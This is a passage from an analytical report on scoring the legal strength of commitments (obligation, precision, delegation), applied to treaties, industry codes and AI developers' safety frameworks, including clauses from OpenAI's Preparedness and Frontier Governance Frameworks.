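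The evidence on this later period is thinner. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that reforms to the programme seemed to have had a positive effect, because members were now more likely to have management systems that reduced their toxic waste. But the article he cited, written with Lenox and Ann Terlaak, came out in 2005, when compulsory certification had only just begun, so its data cannot show the effect of that requirement. Martina Vidovic and colleagues (2019) examined the years after certification became compulsory and found no statistically significant evidence that the programme reduced pollution at members' plants.

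The studies broadly agree that Responsible Care did not cut members' pollution before certification, and the one direct test found no clear reduction afterwards. The difference between the earlier result of 15.9 percent worse and the later one of no clear difference is not good evidence that auditing helped, since the studies used different plants, years and methods. The association also replaced its codes and added the security programme at about the same time as it brought in auditors, so even a clear improvement would have had several possible causes.

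The scope of the audits probably matters more. Auditors certified that a company had a working management system, with assigned duties, records and a process for setting goals, so a company could pass with modest goals for pollution. Interpretation rose on the delegation scales because an outsider, rather than the association itself, now decided whether a system qualified, but that decision did not cover how much a plant released. The auditors, like SBTi's validators under the older climate standard, had firm authority, but not over the question that mattered most to the public.

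### Codes for suppliers and codes for oneself

Half of the company codes in the 1999 study covered the company's own operations, and 43 percent were addressed to business partners. Twelve codes threatened those partners with severe sanctions, usually ending the relationship. Unlike a company's policy for itself, a code for business partners involves a second party that can enforce it. If a clothing brand's contract forbids child labour, the brand can inspect the factory and cancel its orders.

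The supplier promises to follow the code, however, while the brand often promises nothing. A code might read: "Suppliers shall not employ anyone under 15. We may inspect factories." The ban scores 3 for wording and up to level 6 for obligation if it is in the contract, but the sentence about inspections scores 1. The workers are usually not parties to the contract either, as employees of Wal-Mart's suppliers found when they sued. Scorers should record who owes each duty and to whom, or the brand will get credit for its suppliers' promises.

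The brand also has mixed motives for enforcing its code. It moved production abroad to save money, and suppliers usually bear the extra cost of meeting the code. In the interviews that Kolk and van Tulder cite, the purchasing department, which deals with suppliers every day, was often the least involved in the code. Auditors struggled to detect practices that factories disguised. Strict penalties can hurt the people the code is meant to protect, for instance if a factory dismisses children who then find worse work.

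A company relies on its power over its staff to enforce a code it writes for itself. Such a code can have real consequences, as in 1997, when Shell dismissed 23 employees for breaking its rules on corruption. But staff cannot dismiss senior managers, so a salesman who sees them break the company's environmental promises can only complain.

An AI developer usually has both kinds of text. Its usage policy restricts what customers may do with its models, and the developer can cut off a customer who breaks the rules. Its safety framework mostly sets rules for the developer's own managers, who also decide how to enforce them.

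## Combining the three scores

A scorer who has rated a provision's obligation, precision and delegation can report the three scores side by side, as a profile, or combine them into one number. A single number lets the scorer rank hundreds of texts, chart a policy's versions over time or use strength as a variable in a statistical model. Profiles are harder to sort, but they show what each text lacks. Two policies that both score 0.5 may need different changes, such as adding a court to one and a deadline to the other.

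### Ranking texts without weights

Profiles alone are enough to rank some texts. If one text scores at least as high as another on every dimension and higher on at least one, it is stronger however the scorer weights the dimensions. The Montreal Protocol is stronger than the Vienna Ozone Convention because the two match on obligation and delegation and the protocol is more precise.

The eight types in the 2000 article form 28 pairs, and this test ranks 19 of them. In the other nine, each type scores higher on at least one dimension. The Montreal Protocol is more precise than the European antitrust articles, for example, but those articles were backed by courts. A scorer can rank such a pair only by deciding which dimension matters more.

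### The weights implied in 2000

Abbott and colleagues arranged their eight types roughly in order of decreasing legalization. They weighted obligation most heavily, delegation next and precision least, but gave no numerical weights. The simplest weights that fit this order are 3, 2 and 1.

The table below codes each dimension as 1 for high and 0 for low, then gives the weighted sum. The fourth column does the same but counts the "moderate" delegation of types IV and VI as 0.5. The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three scores.

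| Type and example | High on | Weights 3, 2, 1 (out of 6) | Same, moderate delegation as 0.5 | Equal weights (out of 3) | Geometric mean (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. WTO intellectual property rules | All three | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| II. EEC antitrust articles | Obligation, delegation | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| III. Montreal Protocol | Obligation, precision | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| IV. Agenda 21 | Precision, delegation | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
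| V. Vienna Ozone Convention | Obligation | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| VI. World Bank | Delegation | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| VII. Helsinki Final Act | Precision | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| VIII. Group of Seven | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Weights of 3, 2 and 1 tie types IV and V, which Abbott and colleagues declined to rank because they thought the answer depended on the particular forms of obligation, precision and delegation in each case. Other weights in the same order can break the tie either way. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, Agenda 21 (type IV) scores 5 and the Vienna Convention (type V) scores 4, but with 4, 2 and 1, Agenda 21 scores 3 and the Vienna Convention still scores 4. Ranking the dimensions in the article's order settles the other eight open pairs, but this one depends on whether delegation and precision together outweigh obligation.

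Any weights in that order also put type VI above type VII, because delegation counts for more than precision. Abbott and colleagues wrote that one might reasonably reverse this. Their example was the Helsinki Final Act (type VII) and the High Commissioner on National Minorities (type VI), an OSCE official whose mandate was only to prevent conflict. This delegation is administrative and modest, so coding it as fully high exaggerates it. Counting it as half makes the two types tie, and counting it as less than half puts the Final Act ahead. But the High Commissioner actively promoted legal norms in practice, so a score based on the formal mandate may understate the delegation.

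Giving the three scores equal weight treats binding force as no more important than oversight by a weak UN agency. As a result, Agenda 21, which is not legally binding, ties with the Montreal Protocol.

The geometric mean suits a scorer who thinks that strength on one dimension cannot make up for weakness on another. Scores of 1, 0.4 and 0.1 have the same ordinary average as three scores of 0.5, but their geometric mean is only 0.34. But a single zero makes the whole result zero. With high-or-low coding, every type except type I therefore scores zero, so the Montreal Protocol ties with the Group of Seven.

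The geometric mean also depends on whether the scorer averages across clauses before or after combining the dimensions. Suppose a treaty has two binding clauses. One is precise but has no outside interpreter, and the other is vague but has a court to interpret it. Each clause has a zero on one dimension, so each has a geometric mean of 0, and the treaty's average is 0. But if the scorer first averages each dimension across the clauses, the treaty gets 1 for obligation, 0.5 for precision and 0.5 for delegation, with a geometric mean of 0.63. A weighted sum gives the same answer in either order.

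### Turning indicator levels into numbers

Coding everything as high or low discards most of the detail in the indicator lists. To keep that detail, a scorer can subtract 1 from the level and divide by the number of levels minus 1, so that the lowest level becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Level 4 then becomes 3/5, or 0.6, on the six-level obligation scale and 3/4, or 0.75, on the five-level precision scale.

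This formula assumes that every step on a list is the same size, but Abbott and colleagues only put the levels in order. On their list for settling disputes, moving from unstructured bargaining to regular talks adds 0.17, as much as moving from nonbinding to binding arbitration. Step sizes also depend on the length of the list, so one step adds 0.25 for precision but only 0.14 on the eight-level list for making rules.

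The spacing between levels can change a ranking. Suppose a treaty clause only encourages the parties to act (obligation level 3), in terms too general for anyone to tell whether they comply (precision level 1), while a nonbinding guideline (obligation level 2) is fairly exact (precision level 4). Neither delegates anything. With equal spacing and weights of 3 for obligation, 2 for delegation and 1 for precision, the clause scores 1.2 out of 6 and the guideline 1.35. A lawyer might argue that the step from nonbinding to binding is the largest on the list, and place level 2 at 0.1 and level 3 at 0.6. The clause then scores 1.8 and the guideline 1.05. The 2000 article gives no basis for choosing between the two spacings, so a scorer should try both and report whether the ranking changes.

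The lowest score does not always mean that a feature is absent. A regular conference with no powers of its own scores 0 for rule making, the same as having no conference. Numbering the levels from 1 and dividing by the number of levels avoids zeros, which makes the geometric mean more usable. But it gives the Helsinki Final Act 0.17 for obligation, although the text denies any legal intent.

The obligation score is the legal status score multiplied by the wording score, so a clause can never score higher than its document's legal status, however strong its wording. If the developer can amend a binding framework alone, the framework's legal status is level 4, or 0.6. A clause in it with a wording score of 2 out of 3 gets an obligation score of 0.6 × 0.67, or 0.4. Level 3 should not be used for legal status in this calculation, because it already reflects weak wording.

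The four delegation grades, from none to high, become 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. A scorer who needs a single figure can average the scores for fact-finding and interpretation, which weights them equally.

### Weighting precision when nobody else interprets the text

Abbott and colleagues gave precision the least weight in their table but considered it especially important between states, because there are few international courts and governments usually interpret vague norms for themselves.

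Both positions make sense if the importance of precision depends on delegation. Vagueness matters less in a type II arrangement, where a court can fill in the details. When nobody but the author interprets a text, exact wording is the main limit on what the author can later claim to have promised. A weighted sum misses this difference because it deducts the same amount for vagueness whether or not a court exists.

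Two Cold War promises show how much the weight matters. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the parties undertook to pursue negotiations on disarmament. The treaty has a withdrawal clause (0.6) and the disarmament article promises only an effort (2 out of 3 for wording), so the promise scores 0.4 for obligation. Its precision is level 2 at best, or 0.25. The Helsinki Final Act's rule on announcing large military manoeuvres 21 days ahead scores 0 for obligation and 1 for precision. Neither text provides for an outside interpreter.

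| Weights for obligation, delegation, precision | Disarmament promise | Manoeuvres rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1.70 | 2.00 |

The treaty is better for a government that wants grounds for a legal claim, but the Helsinki rule is better for showing that a neighbour broke its word, because the government can count troops and days.

A voluntary safety framework with no disclaimer is at level 2 for legal status, and usually only the company interprets it before a release. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, a firmly worded provision in such a framework scores 0.6 out of 6 if it is completely vague and 1.6 if it is fully exact. Most of the difference between two such provisions therefore comes from precision, which has the smallest weight.

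A scorer who compares only voluntary frameworks has good reason to give precision more weight than delegation. Changing the weights doesn't make the promises any more binding, so the scorer should not rank the results alongside treaties or statutes scored with the original weights. Whichever weights they use, scorers should publish the profile of three scores first, then the combined score and its formula, and then say whether another plausible set of weights changes the ranking.

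### Torture, disappearances and democracy in Latin America

Researchers have also tested whether conduct is better where rules are more legalized, and critics of the 2000 definition relied on one of these tests. Lutz and Sikkink's *International Human Rights Law and Practice in Latin America* (2000) compares the bans on torture and forced disappearance with the right to democratic government. The evidence includes treaties, court cases, interviews and reports by Amnesty International and the United Nations. Some of the cases came from Uruguay, Paraguay, Argentina, Honduras and Guatemala.

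Torture was the most legalized. A widely ratified UN convention defines it in detail, and in 1980 a United States court accepted a Paraguayan family's claim under international law. Latin American governments did not adopt a regional convention on disappearances until 1994. On democracy, the Organization of American States (OAS) adopted a resolution in 1991 on responding to coups. An amendment to its charter that allows it to suspend a government that has seized power by force took effect in 1997.

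Governments improved their conduct on all three norms during the 1990s, but least on torture. Lutz and Sikkink concluded that differences in legalization were not the main explanation. They credited a "norms cascade", a broad shift in which governments across the region came to accept a connected group of human rights norms, backed by both legal and political pressure.

Lutz and Sikkink report that binding human rights norms increased in number, precision and delegation between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s. The number of OAS members that accepted the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights over disputes rose from 10 in 1990 to 21 in 1999. Plotting a combined score by year would show law and conduct improving together, but comparing the three norms would show the least progress where the law was strongest.

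Neither comparison isolates the effect of law. Police can torture someone without anyone outside knowing, while a coup is public and other governments can respond the same day. Governments may also write their strictest rules for the abuses that are hardest to stop. The three norms are not independent cases either, since nearly all the countries that practised disappearances also practised torture.

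### Environmental regimes

Böhmelt and Pilster (2010), in *International Environmental Regimes*, tested statistically how legalization and flexibility affect the performance of international environmental institutions, keeping the dimensions separate. Regimes with clearly defined rules tended to deal with their environmental problem more effectively. Böhmelt and Pilster found no evidence that hard law worked better than soft law or that delegation made a difference. Of the kinds of flexibility they tested, only the use of regular bodies instead of subsidiary ones seemed to help.

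A combined score could easily have hidden this result. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, precision makes up only a sixth of the total, and the rest comes from the two dimensions that showed no link to performance. A researcher who tested only the total might have concluded that legalization has little to do with performance.

The finding is still weaker evidence for precision than it sounds, because it is hard to measure how well a regime works. A companion study, Böhmelt and Pilster's *Zur Problematik kollektiven Handelns* (2011), used the International Regimes Database, which divides 23 environmental regimes into 124 problems. One to four of the 48 experts rated each variable. Their ratings of how much cooperation a regime demanded matched 54 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, the share of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieved,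 is therefore (54 − 27) / (100 − 27), or 0.37. Böhmelt and Pilster considered that satisfactory, but a ranking built on such ratings could change with a different panel.

The 2011 study also shows how a measure of success can overlap with a measure of strength. Its outcome was depth of cooperation, measured partly by how dense and specific a regime's rules were, so part of any correlation between precision and that outcome would exist by definition.

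### Agreements on polluted rivers

Instead of expert ratings, *Do Binding Beat Nonbinding Agreements?* (Köppel and Sprinz, 2019) uses pollution measurements from European rivers that cross a border. It measures how much oxygen microbes use to break down organic waste, mostly from sewage. The main analysis compares rivers under binding agreements, nonbinding agreements and no agreement from 1990 to 2007, controlling for lasting differences between rivers and for changes that affected all of them in a given year.

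With all the political and economic controls included, binding agreements were associated with roughly a quarter less of this pollution. Nonbinding agreements made no detectable difference. The result for binding agreements held when Köppel and Sprinz left out the Danube basin, the only one where the first agreement was nonbinding.

The researchers sorted agreements by legal form, then by whether their combined score for precision and delegation was high or low, rather than adding up the three dimensions. Binding agreements that scored high did better than the other three groups. This fits the idea that the dimensions reinforce one another, which a weighted sum cannot express. But because the score combines precision with delegation, the comparison cannot show which of the two helped. The precision index also included depth (how much an agreement demanded), which may account for some of its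 effect.

The river study and the 2010 study conflict on whether binding form matters. They differ in subject and in what they measured, and the river study covers only 15 binding and nine nonbinding agreements. The earlier research that Köppel and Sprinz reviewed was also divided. One group of scholars found that legalization made regimes more effective. Another group, which included some of the same people, found that binding rules improved compliance only marginally at best and that nonbinding rules did better at solving problems. Taken as a whole, this research does not support any particular set of weights.

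### Why strength does not forecast compliance

Two equally strong promises can have different outcomes. Any formula for combining the three scores gives the paper mill's contract limits of 40 and 95 tonnes the same result, because the limits differ only in depth, which the scores don't measure. But a mill that discharges 70 tonnes breaks the first limit and keeps to the second.

Authors also choose their promises, so good compliance with high-scoring texts may only reflect targets they already expected to meet. When authors write their strictest rules for the worst problems, as may have happened with torture, compliance with high-scoring texts looks poor even if the rules helped. A correlation found in one field may therefore be missing or reversed in another.

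A country can also comply with a commitment without solving the problem it addresses. In *Stronger institutional performance correlates with ecological effectiveness*, Böhmelt distinguishes between whether environmental organizations achieve compliance with their stated objectives and whether environmental quality measurably improves. A country can build every treatment plant that a river treaty requires and still see the water get worse as its cities grow.

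Forecasting whether a promise will be kept requires information that is not in the text, including what the author would lose by keeping it, whether the author could bear that loss, and how the author has treated similar promises before. When an AI developer promises to pause, the loss depends heavily on how close its competitors are when the pause falls due, which none of the three scores measures.

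## Scoring clauses from AI developers' safety frameworks

No published study appears to have scored AI developers' safety frameworks for obligation, precision and delegation. Several groups have graded the frameworks, but mostly on the quality of risk management or the company's conduct, so their grades do not convert directly into scores for the strength of a commitment.

### What the existing ratings measure

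*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) is an early scheme, from a time when only four companies had published a framework. It proposes grading frameworks from A to F on each of seven criteria, with 21 indicators to make the criteria concrete. Two criteria concern whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, three concern whether the company will follow it, and two concern whether outsiders can check. The paper includes sample grades for imaginary frameworks but rates no real company.

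Alaga and colleagues acknowledged that many of their rubric's criteria are hard to measure objectively, that neighbouring grades may be hard to tell apart, and that every criterion has the same weight although they are unlikely to matter equally. Feasibility, which measures how difficult the commitments are to meet, can also conflict with credibility, which measures whether the framework would keep risks acceptable. A company that promises little would presumably get a good grade for feasibility and a poor one for credibility.

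In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria and gave quotations and reasons for each score. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

| Group of criteria | Median score | Score if one company adopted every leading practice |
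|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The last row suggests that a typical company could triple its score by copying its competitors, which is a useful answer to a developer who calls stronger commitments impractical. But the 54 percent is probably a little too high. It combines the highest of twelve scores on each criterion, so if the graders were too generous to one company on one criterion, the error stays in the total, whereas it would barely change a median.

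Stelling and colleagues also found that most frameworks describe major decisions, like pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which lower obligation scores. It is often unclear who has the final say on these decisions. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it will tolerate. The paper's percentages can't serve as obligation scores, because they also reflect many things besides wording, such as whether the company has a senior risk officer.

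Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored companies' conduct rather than the wording of their commitments. Fifteen companies had made eight promises to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The researchers split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one it had published enough evidence of meeting. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent; the average was 53 percent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it.

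A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish such evidence, and they have good reasons not to disclose security details. Apple had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but the scoring method probably explains part of that pattern, because some indicators give points for taking part in a forum that shares information about risks.

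The table sorts some of the criteria from the three papers.

| Criterion | Rating | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders understand what the commitments entail? | Alaga and colleagues | Precision |
| Do third parties scrutinize the framework? | Alaga and colleagues | Delegation, if the company gave them the job |
| How difficult is it to meet the commitments? | Alaga and colleagues | Depth, in reverse |
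| How likely is the company to comply? | Alaga and colleagues | Compliance, as a forecast |
| Does the framework define how much risk is tolerable? | Stelling and colleagues | Precision |
| Does it commit the company to pause if safeguards fall short? | Stelling and colleagues | Obligation |
| Does the company have an executive risk officer? | Stelling and colleagues | An internal check, outside all five categories |
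| Do outsiders attack the model to find its weaknesses? | Wang and colleagues | Compliance |
| Does the company limit staff access to model weights? | Wang and colleagues | Compliance |

None of these criteria compares a promise with what the company would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues came closest by recommending that companies report what they had changed since making a commitment. Stelling and colleagues' survey of earlier ratings mentions none that uses obligation, precision and delegation. Coggins and colleagues' grades for OpenAI's framework, from "request" to "refuse", overlap mainly with obligation.

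### Two texts from OpenAI

OpenAI is a convenient test case because it publishes two texts about the same dangers. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a voluntary policy, which the company calls a "living document" in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI has designated the other text, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under California's SB 53, and the text is also the public summary of the framework that OpenAI keeps under the EU Code of Practice. When it published this second text on 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the first remained the foundation of its approach.

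Three of the four clauses scored here come from version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), and the fourth comes from its Frontier Governance Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, so those three scores apply only to version 2. Four clauses from one company are enough to demonstrate the method but not to rank developers.

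Each clause gets a level for legal status, a wording score from 0 to 3, a level for precision and a grade for delegation. The first round of scoring ignores SB 53 and treats both documents as voluntary policies without a disclaimer, which puts them at level 2 for legal status.

### Halting development

OpenAI's highest capability threshold is called "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. Under the framework, OpenAI's response is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

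The verb "halt" is an imperative, which counts as a requirement and scores 3. The wording score drops to 2 because the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards in response to a rival's behaviour also covers Critical models, and OpenAI itself judges whether one of that clause's conditions is met. Precision is level 4 because it is fairly clear what halting means and whether OpenAI has written the standards down. No outsider has a role under the halting clause.

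A rival coding puts precision at level 2. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' safety practices, objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the responses to Critical thresholds "are not yet specified". If the Critical standard is unknown, nobody can tell whether given safeguards would meet it. The clause also ends the halt once OpenAI has specified the safeguards, and it does not mention building them. A separate clause requires working safeguards during development, so the halt clause is weaker on its own than when read with the rest of the document.

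The clause also does not settle whether a halt should begin when OpenAI cannot rule out Critical capabilities or when it confirms them. For Astra, the first model to reach the threshold, the two dates were 25 days apart. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it announced that the model met the threshold. The scores do not measure compliance, so they do not reflect whether OpenAI stopped work on Astra in August.

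In the same framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the text before any model reached the Critical level. That sentence scores only 1 for wording, because "expect" introduces a forecast. OpenAI was still rewriting the text on 18 August, after the first announcement about Astra.

### Safeguards before release

Models that reach the "High" threshold, which is below Critical, "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before OpenAI deploys them. Read with the adjustment clause, the rule scores 2 for wording, and its precision is level 2 because of the word "sufficiently". The framework lists possible safeguards in an appendix but warns readers not to treat them as a definitive checklist.

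The higher score fits the wording better than a 1, which is the strongest alternative. A scorer could justify a 1 by concluding that the company judges every condition of its own promise, since OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model has crossed the threshold and is responsible for assessing whether the safeguards are good enough. But these passages assign work to people inside the company without making the company's opinion conclusive, as a self-judging clause would.

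The group must also consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. If a rival releases a dangerous model, OpenAI could therefore judge weaker safeguards sufficient without using the adjustment clause, which would require a public announcement. Stelling and colleagues noticed that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let standards fall across the industry.

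### The rule in the SB 53 document

Under the Frontier Governance Framework, a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels "is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented that sufficiently minimize risk". This scores 2 because it is a present-tense sentence with a trigger. A scorer could argue that "not deployed unless" means the same as "deployed only if", which scores 3, but the score would still be limited to 2 because OpenAI decides how much risk it accepts. Precision is level 2 because "acceptable" and "sufficiently" are both standards.

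The rival coding gives the wording a 0 because, according to the document's introduction, the document records OpenAI's "current technical and organizational processes". On that reading, the sentence describes current practice, so if OpenAI changed its practice, the sentence would be out of date but the company would not have broken a promise.

The framework also commits OpenAI to writing down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and when that justification might stop holding. This duty should have its own entry because it is easier to check than the rule itself, at least for someone who can demand the record.

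### Outside testing

The fourth clause says that if OpenAI deems that a model warrants deeper testing, then "when available and feasible, OpenAI will work with third-parties to independently evaluate models". "Will" scores 3, but OpenAI judges whether a model warrants deeper testing, so the wording score is 2. Precision is level 3. Outsiders could find out whether a third party had tested the model, but the clause doesn't specify who tests, what they test or how long they get.

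Delegation is "none", as it is for the White House accord, because the clause itself appoints nobody. Fact-finding and interpretation could instead both be scored "low", because under the framework outsiders are expected to examine what OpenAI selects, and the Safety Advisory Group may ask experts for their opinion. OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four assessors have their own delegation scores.

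### The combined scores

For the halt clause, level 2 for legal status becomes 0.2 and a wording score of 2 becomes 0.67, which multiply to give 0.13 for obligation. Precision at level 4 becomes 0.75, and delegation is 0. With weights of 3 for obligation, 2 for delegation and 1 for precision, the clause scores 0.4 + 0 + 0.75, or 1.15 out of 6. The second weighting swaps the weights of delegation and precision.

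| Clause | Wording | Precision | Delegation | Weights 3, 2, 1 | Weights 3, 1, 2 | Rival coding | Rival scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Halt at "Critical" | 2 | 4 | None | 1.15 | 1.90 | Precision 2 | 0.65 and 0.90 |
| 2. Safeguards at "High" | 2 | 2 | None | 0.65 | 0.90 | Wording 1 | 0.45 and 0.70 |
| 3. No deployment above acceptable risk | 2 | 2 | None | 0.65 | 0.90 | Wording 0 | 0.25 and 0.50 |
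| 4. Outside testing | 2 | 3 | None | 0.90 | 1.40 | Delegation low | 1.57 and 1.73 |

The four clauses rank in the same order under each weighting, but coding a single clause differently can change that order. If a scorer accepts AI Lab Watch's objection to the halt clause, that clause falls from first place to a tie for last. If a scorer codes the outside testing clause as low delegation, it moves from second place to first under the first weighting.

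A promise from another company shows that the number is a poor guide to what a clause requires. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, by 1 January 2027. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed the goal on 6 October.

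The goal has a deadline and a test of success, so its precision is level 4. Anthropic wrote "we will" but called the promise a goal and had only "moderate confidence" of achieving it, so the wording scores 2. Anthropic also judged the result itself. The goal therefore gets 1.15 and 1.90, the same as OpenAI's halt clause, although it commits Anthropic only to a research project. The halt clause commits OpenAI to stopping work on its most valuable product.

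### With and without SB 53

SB 53 changes two of the scores for a framework that it requires. Legal status is at level 4, and interpretation rises from none to high because a court's reading of the framework would bind the company. Fact-finding stays at none because the Act does not provide for anyone to examine the models. The average for delegation becomes 0.5.

| Clause | Without SB 53 | If SB 53 applied | Which applies to OpenAI |
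|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Halt at "Critical" | 1.15 | 2.95 | Without |
| 2. Safeguards at "High" | 0.65 | 2.45 | Without |
| 3. No deployment above acceptable risk | 0.65 | 2.45 | With |
| 4. Outside testing | 0.90 | 2.70 | Without |

These figures use weights of 3, 2 and 1. The Act would add 1.8 points to each clause, 0.8 for legal status and 1.0 for the court. With the second weighting, it would add 1.3. But only the third clause is in the document that OpenAI designated under the Act. That clause scores 2.45, more than twice as much as the halt clause, although the halt clause requires more. SB 53 also makes the rival coding of the third clause hard to defend, because a company that must comply with its framework can hardly claim that a sentence in it is only a description.

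The two documents differ on several other points.

| Point | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cyber threshold | "Critical" | Tier 3, in almost the same words |
| Response at that threshold | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No separate response for the tier |
| Harm covered | Thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
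| Models used only inside the company | Includes significant agents | Only in some cases |
| Outside testing | "Will", if OpenAI deems it warranted | "May" |

OpenAI copied the description of the most dangerous cyber models into the legally relevant document but left out the promise to halt. The newer text is broader in that it covers much smaller disasters. Its wording score for outside testing drops from 2 to 1, because "we may solicit" input from experts leaves OpenAI free not to ask.

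A scorer could give the voluntary Preparedness Framework more credit. The Frontier Governance Framework states that the two texts together describe OpenAI's practices, and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company decides on deployment. A court might treat that appendix as part of the legally required document. Treating the halt clause as binding too would be a much larger step, because the Frontier Governance Framework never mentions it.

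The third clause's legal status also varies by risk. The clause covers four kinds of danger, including harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections. Manipulation by itself is not on SB 53's list of catastrophic risks, so for that danger the clause probably stays at level 2 and scores 0.65.

Anthropic also has two documents, a main policy and a compliance framework. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticized the compliance framework as a weaker alternative to the main policy, with no binding provisions on models that the company uses internally. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces his list of complaints. A scorer should check Calvin's claim against the text, but anyone who scores a developer's best-known policy and assumes that SB 53 covers it may be scoring the wrong document.

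### Finer steps for company texts

Without SB 53, all four clauses score level 2 for legal status and "none" for delegation. Most other voluntary frameworks would probably get the same scores, since a clause takes its legal status from its document and Stelling and colleagues found that independent oversight was largely absent. Even the lowest level of the 2000 list for settling disputes, political bargaining, needs two parties, so a text that its author interprets alone falls below the list.

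Scorers can distinguish these texts by adding a letter to the scores for legal status and delegation. The letter for legal status shows what the company promises about changing the text, and the letter for delegation shows what it promises about outsiders it has not yet appointed.

| Step | Legal status, within level 2 | Delegation, within "none" |
|---|---|---|
| a | No promise about changes | No mention of outsiders |
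| b | The company will publish changes afterwards | The company may consult outsiders |
| c | The company will give notice before a change applies | The company will use outsiders if it sees a need |
| d | The company needs an outsider's consent to change the text | The company will use outsiders in every case, or for every model above a stated threshold |

Without SB 53, the Frontier Governance Framework would be at step b for legal status, because OpenAI promises to publish material changes and its reasons for them within 30 days. OpenAI also presents those changes to a committee of its foundation's board for oversight, but that is an internal check. A change log is not enough for step b if the company never promised to keep one, because the step depends on what the company has to do in future.

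On delegation, OpenAI's newer text is at step b and the Preparedness Framework is at step c. The White House accord is at step d because the companies promised to partner with an outside auditor or evaluator without reserving the right to decide whether they need one. Without these steps, all three would score "none".

The letters should only break ties between texts at the same level. If they added to the combined score, a company could make its voluntary policy look as strong as a weakly worded treaty duty by promising to announce changes to the policy. The letters also don't affect how wording and precision are scored, so the condition "if we deem" still lowers the obligation score of OpenAI's outside testing clause.

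To move that clause from step c to step d, OpenAI would have to replace "if we deem that a deployment warrants deeper testing" with "if a model reaches the High threshold". It would also have to remove "when available and feasible", because otherwise it could still release a model untested if it found no suitable evaluator in time.
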